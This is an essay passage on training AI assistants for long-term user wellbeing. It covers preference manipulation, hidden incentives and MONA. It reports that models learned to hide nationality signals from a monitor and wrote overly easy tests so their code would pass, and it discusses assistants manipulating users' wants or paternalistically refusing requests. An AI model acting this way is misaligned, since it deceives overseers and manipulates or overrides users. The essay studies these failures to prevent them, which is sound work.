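| One year | Programming test without AI, life satisfaction, and which version people would now choose |

At six weeks, the researchers predict the one-year results using a surrogate index built from older data, and publish the prediction. They also publish a prediction based on same-day ratings alone. A single trial can show whether an existing index works for assistants, but it can't produce a new one.

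The researchers pay everyone for the one-year survey, including people who have stopped using the assistant. They decide in advance to analyze complete beginners and people with few social ties as separate groups. After the survey, they pay 2,000 randomly chosen participants to stop using AI assistants for four weeks and compare them with 2,000 others who keep using them. These groups are large enough to detect an effect on mood of about 0.09 standard deviations, the size that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, if nearly everyone takes part to the end.

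The developer commits beforehand to a rule for reading the results. It will adopt coaching if the coached group scores higher on the final programming test and the data rule out a loss of life satisfaction greater than 0.05 standard deviations. If both conditions are met but the coached group gave lower ratings on the day, choosing by immediate approval would have picked the wrong version for these people. If the coached group learned no more than the other group, the developer has no reason to withhold the code.

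## Should assistants be trained for long-term outcomes instead?

Developers have good reason to judge an assistant's answers by their likely later effects. Rewarding the assistant for how satisfied its users are months later is riskier, because it could earn that reward by changing what they want instead of serving them. Several proposals aim to add foresight to training without creating this incentive, but the works that make them report no trial in which an assistant trained that way left people better off months later. The case for each proposal rests on theory, small experiments, and what happened when social media and video platforms made a similar change.

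### Ways to train for later outcomes

Raters could compare whole conversations instead of single answers. Anderson and colleagues suggest preferring conversations that end in less regret or greater clarity. This takes a lot of work, because someone has to find out how each conversation turned out. Developers could reduce that work by training a second model to predict the outcome partway through, then crediting each reply with the change in that prediction. If a hint raises a student's predicted chance of passing an unaided test from 40% to 46%, it earns a credit of 0.06. The credits add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the assistant can't gain extra credit by lowering the prediction and raising it again. But this method only divides the reward among the replies, and the developer still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

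Developers could also ask people to rate an answer again weeks later, or show raters a simulation of the consequences, as Liang and colleagues did in their shopping experiment. Later ratings are slow to collect, and the usefulness of a simulation depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

Training an assistant on written principles, such as those in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, requires no outcome data. Another model can judge the assistant's answers against the principles, but it may have to guess what the user would endorse on reflection.

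Another proposal keeps approval as the goal but limits how much harm the assistant may do. In the earlier example with 20 tasks, finishing a task earned 0.9 units of approval and cost the student a point of ability, while coaching earned 0.7 and added two points. Suppose the student's ability must not fall. If the assistant finishes $f$ of the tasks, it must satisfy

$$-f + 2\,(20 - f) \ge 0,$$

so it can finish at most 13 and must coach the student through seven. Total approval is then 16.6, compared with 18 for finishing everything and 14 for coaching throughout. The limit prevents the loss of skill at a small cost in approval, but it gives the assistant no reason to teach more than the minimum. Anderson and colleagues propose similar limits on unjustified agreement, encouragement to escalate a conflict, and manipulation.

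They would combine several of these methods in a mode that the user chooses: a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with the user, or a coach that challenges them. When the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. The assistant would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or signs of lost sleep. It might point out the pattern, ask whether the user wants a different mode, or suggest outside help. The company would have to publish what each mode is optimized for.

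Some critics think that instructions and interface design could improve long-term outcomes without new training. Anderson and colleagues reply that an assistant trained on approval would keep working against such instructions, which seems too strong as a general claim. In the Turkish school trial, instructions alone turned GPT-4 into a tutor that did not lower exam scores. Instructions may be less reliable in long emotional conversations, where the user pushes back.

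### Why a longer horizon can reward influence

All of these proposals need an account of what is good for the user, and that account becomes unstable if the assistant can change what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem by describing a person at any moment by a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges the system's actions. The same action can be good according to one state and bad according to another, and the system's actions can move the person between states.

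In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates being shown one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates the next one at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0, and that the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them:

$$R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(a_H)$$

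$H$ is the number of steps the system plans for, $a_t$ is its action at step $t$, and $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ is the rating Bob gives that action as the person he is at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives a total rating of −100 over one step, 0 over two, +100 over three and +800 over ten. A system that plans for one step leaves Bob alone, while one that plans for three or more turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

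Influence can be worthwhile even when the gain is much smaller than in this example. If changing someone reduces reward by $c$ once and then adds $g$ at every later step, it increases total reward over $H$ steps whenever $(H-1)\,g > c$. With $c$ = 100 and $g$ = 1, that takes 102 steps, which is less than four months for an assistant that someone uses every day. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after changing. If the changed person is easier to satisfy on average, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

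An assistant could face the same choice with the programming student. Teaching someone to program takes months of effort and frustration. Persuading them that nobody needs to program any more might make them just as satisfied with finished code, and much sooner. If training rewarded long-term satisfaction, it would favour persuasion. A test of unaided skill is harder to influence this way, because wanting to program less doesn't help anyone pass it. The assistant could still prepare the student narrowly for that test, as some of the calculus professors may have done.

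### Which version of the person should count?

A developer could try to remove the incentive by choosing whose judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices and find that each either permits unwanted influence or can make the system so cautious that it does almost nothing. The table applies these choices to Bob over ten steps.

| Whose judgment counts | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
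|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him | Influence pays if the horizon is long enough |
| Bob at the end | Converts him, even with a one-step horizon | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Bob as he would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help people improve on that development |
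| Bob at each moment, with no change to that development allowed | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Bob at the next step only | Leaves him alone | Ignores later costs |
| One version of Bob chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Every possible Bob, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

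Counting only the person's original wishes can also lead to harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He would hate being a poet, but an assistant that counted only his original wishes would encourage him to become one, and would keep urging him to continue after he had come to regret it.

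The cautious choices have the opposite problem of blocking influence that people would come to value. Suppose the student resents being coached at first, rating it at −100, but later values it at +100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so every rule that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also rules out coaching the student. Most people would call Bob's change manipulation and the student's change education, but the mathematics doesn't distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. Their examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would.

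The problem affects current methods too. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human ratings to counting only the judgment of the person as they are at the end, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Simulated hindsight solves part of the problem by removing the reward for misleading a buyer about a television, but Liang and colleagues' formula treats the buyer's preferences as fixed. An assistant can still be rewarded for changing what someone wants if that person rates the outcome afterward.

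### Why keeping the horizon short is not enough

Training only for the present moment can still reward harmful influence, although Bob's example seems to favour such training. Clickbait attracts a reader today but reduces the reader's trust in the site, so a system that counts only today's click will always choose it. A system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Extending the horizon therefore makes slow forms of influence possible and worth an initial loss of reward, but it also lets training account for harm that eventually lowers the reward.

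A horizon that developers intend to be short may also become longer. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems that could score better by changing the people or conditions they would encounter later. It calls the incentive to do this hidden if the system does not act on it, and tested whether a change in the training method could reveal it.

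In one test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earned 0.5 more in the current round, while cooperating raised the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperated would average 0 per round, and one that always defected would average −0.5. The researchers trained the learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should have defected. With a basic training method, they almost always did.

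The researchers then trained a group of learners and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still learned only from its current round. But learners that had cooperated earlier now had better conditions, so they scored well and the selection process copied them. With large groups, cooperation often became common. Cooperating was the right choice over many rounds, but the researchers had set out to train learners that ignored the future.

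The same selection process had a more worrying effect in a simulated news service, where recommending a topic increased readers' interest in it. The recommenders predicted clicks more accurately, but their readers' interests also changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between separate copies of its environment so that it could not benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Because the researchers built the changes in readers' interests into that simulation, it shows that selection can strengthen such changes but not how large they are in practice.

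A developer could create a similar process by accident if it trained every version of an assistant on immediate ratings, then released whichever version brought the most users back after three months. The developer would be selecting for influence on users over those three months, even though no single version had learned to plan ahead.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

"Horizon" can mean how far ahead the judge looks when deciding whether an answer is good, or how late a reward can come and still be credited to an answer that helped bring it about. A short horizon in the first sense can cause harm, because a judge who looks only at the present misses the student's lost practice. In the second sense it can protect against harm, since crediting later rewards to earlier answers means the assistant gains from shaping the user who will give them.

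Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose combining a far-sighted judge with short-sighted training. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes its reward for the current step plus the rewards it expects later. Under MONA, the learner maximizes only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

The first term is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what follows. For example, a teacher might predict how well a hint will prepare the student for an exam and reward the assistant for that prediction. The student's later ratings would not affect the reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to influence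 the overseer's approval.

The researchers tested MONA on a task that resembles the lending problem. A language model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It summarized an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical details, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, the model received the same feedback but did not learn to signal nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing it.

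In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its programs passed them but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

The researchers then changed how they calculated approval in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and rewarded the summary according to the resulting decision, instead of estimating whether the summary was good. The hidden hints came back, because a summary that steered the copy towards the right decision got a higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including Liang and colleagues' simulations, and argue that an overseer's forecast will be safer for systems far more capable than people.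 An assistant could similarly learn to steer a simulated user towards whatever gets a high rating. This risk doesn't contradict the shopping experiment, where the main danger was false information about products.

MONA would not solve most of the problems with current assistants. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't prevent sycophancy in a single answer, and they don't recommend it for today's systems. An agent trained with it would also miss good strategies that no overseer would recognize as good. Its success with an assistant would depend on the quality of the overseer's forecasts, though rough ones may still be useful. In a simple game where an agent pushed boxes around a grid, quite inaccurate forecasts could still produce the intended behaviour, but the agent then had to look a few steps further ahead.

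Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a model that evaluates answers against written principles can serve as the overseer. If the model were also given what the student had said about wanting to learn, it could reward a hint for its likely later value without anyone tracking the student for a year.

### What platforms learned from rewarding return visits

Recommender systems have already made a similar change. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a combination of clicks and viewing time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that clicks fell at first but more users kept coming back in the long run. At least by the company's own measure, taking a longer view corrected a real fault in maximizing clicks alone.

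Other companies trained their systems directly for return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that learned to shorten the time before people next opened the app. In a live test lasting more than 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often than with the company's earlier method. The number of daily users rose by 0.2%, and the share who returned after seven days rose by 0.063%. These increases are small, but the app has a very large number of users. Cai and colleagues assumed that returning reflects satisfaction and did not measure well-being. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier research showing that people may also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they lack alternatives.

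Spotify chose a narrower goal, the number of days on which someone listened to a newly discovered podcast during the first 60. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that whether people listened again the next day predicted this number poorly, but the first ten days together predicted it fairly well. The company could therefore train for a two-month outcome without waiting two months for each result. An earlier Spotify paper, *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), describes a live experiment in which training for lasting habits greatly increased regular listening to the recommended items. Companies can therefore train for later outcomes and get more of the outcome they choose, although a listening habit may not be good for the listener.

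Where companies did measure well-being, they found little change. In 2018, Facebook altered its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and users who had gone six months without it. An Instagram study found that hiding the number of likes reduced negative comparisons with other people by 2% but had no effect on well-being. Changes in ranking usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, which would make a very weak training signal.

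Narrower goals were easier to reach. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers but could hardly raise teenagers' general well-being. Asking people about specific posts also helped. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. This suggests that work on assistants should start with specific outcomes, such as how well people perform a task without help or whether they regret a decision, instead of a general score for how well someone's life is going.

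### Respecting requests and honouring goals

Any of these methods could make an assistant paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. There is a strong case for doing what users ask, because they usually know more about their lives than the assistant does. The student who wants finished code may have a sick parent and a deadline tonight. A company that trained its assistant on one idea of a good life would apply that idea to hundreds of millions of people who disagree about it. Anderson and colleagues also cite research showing that people resist heavy-handed guidance.

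But a request is only part of what someone wants. If a student said last week that they wanted to pass an exam without help, asking for code today may undermine that goal. Reminding them of it gives weight to their own judgment, and they can still ask for the code. The case for a reminder is much weaker when the assistant is only guessing that someone ought to want to learn. Denton and colleagues likewise want developers to balance immediate and later interests, and warn against replacing people's preferences with a single fixed idea of welfare.

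Considered goals can also change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may be giving in to a craving, or she may have decided that the diet isn't worth it. Her original instruction would be pointless if the assistant always let her override it, but she couldn't change her mind if it never did.

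An assistant could settle many cases by asking. It could ask the student once whether they want to learn or just need the code, and check again when their requests suggest that the answer has changed. Recent models already gave less directive answers when Cheng and colleagues told them that a user wanted to work things out alone.

Companies could also show people how they use an assistant and let them decide whether to change. Many of the people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues were surprised and dissatisfied when they saw how often they had handed personal judgments to AI, and said they intended to do so less. The researchers did not report whether people acted on these intentions. The risk of paternalism was low because the assistant did not have to refuse anything.

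Users could also set the time horizon themselves. Alice might decide in advance that the assistant should remind her of her diet once and then place the order, or that it should wait until the next morning. She would choose how firmly her earlier decision binds her, and could change this when she was not hungry.

The effect of these options depends heavily on the default setting. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people turned on a setting that hides the number of likes, but 35% left it on when it was the default. An opt-in well-being mode might therefore reach very few people, and perhaps not those who most need it. Turning it on by default would reach more people but would make the company's view of their interests the norm. A company could instead ask every new user to choose, with neither option preselected. Anderson and colleagues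 acknowledge that the wording of the options can still steer people, so they want outsiders to be able to check it.

### Comparing the proposals

The proposals differ most in what they reward. The more the reward depends on how users later feel or behave, the more an assistant can gain by changing the users.

| Proposal | Data needed | Incentive to influence users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole conversations | Ratings of complete conversations, ideally with later outcomes | Moderate, since early replies can shape the final rating | In Williams and colleagues' simulations, later ratings in the same conversation still rewarded risky advice |
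| Later ratings or return visits | Weeks or months of follow-up | Strong, since changed wants can raise the score | Return visits rose in Cai and colleagues' test, which did not measure well-being |
| Simulated hindsight | A model of what happens after the advice | Removes the gain from false hopes but not from changed wants | Better purchases in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment |
| Written principles | Principles and a judge to apply them | Weak, but the assistant gains from impressing the judge | Little about later effects on users |
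| Limits on measured harm | Regular measurements of the harm | Weak for a skill test, stronger for self-reports | Statistical guarantees for automated decisions such as loans |
| MONA | An overseer who can forecast effects | Weak, but the assistant gains from impressing the overseer | Farquhar and colleagues' two language-model experiments and a simple game |
| Opt-in well-being mode | Users' stated goals and voluntary follow-ups | Depends on the training signal | A proposal by Anderson and colleagues |

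Of these options, the most promising combination for current assistants is to judge each answer by written principles and the user's stated goals, with limits on a few specific harms. Developers could then use long-term outcomes mainly to test whether the principles work. If a year-long trial showed that students had learned less, the developer could work out why and revise the principle. Outcomes would still affect training, but less strongly. A company that tried hundreds of versions and kept the one with the most satisfied users after a year would again be selecting for influence, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.
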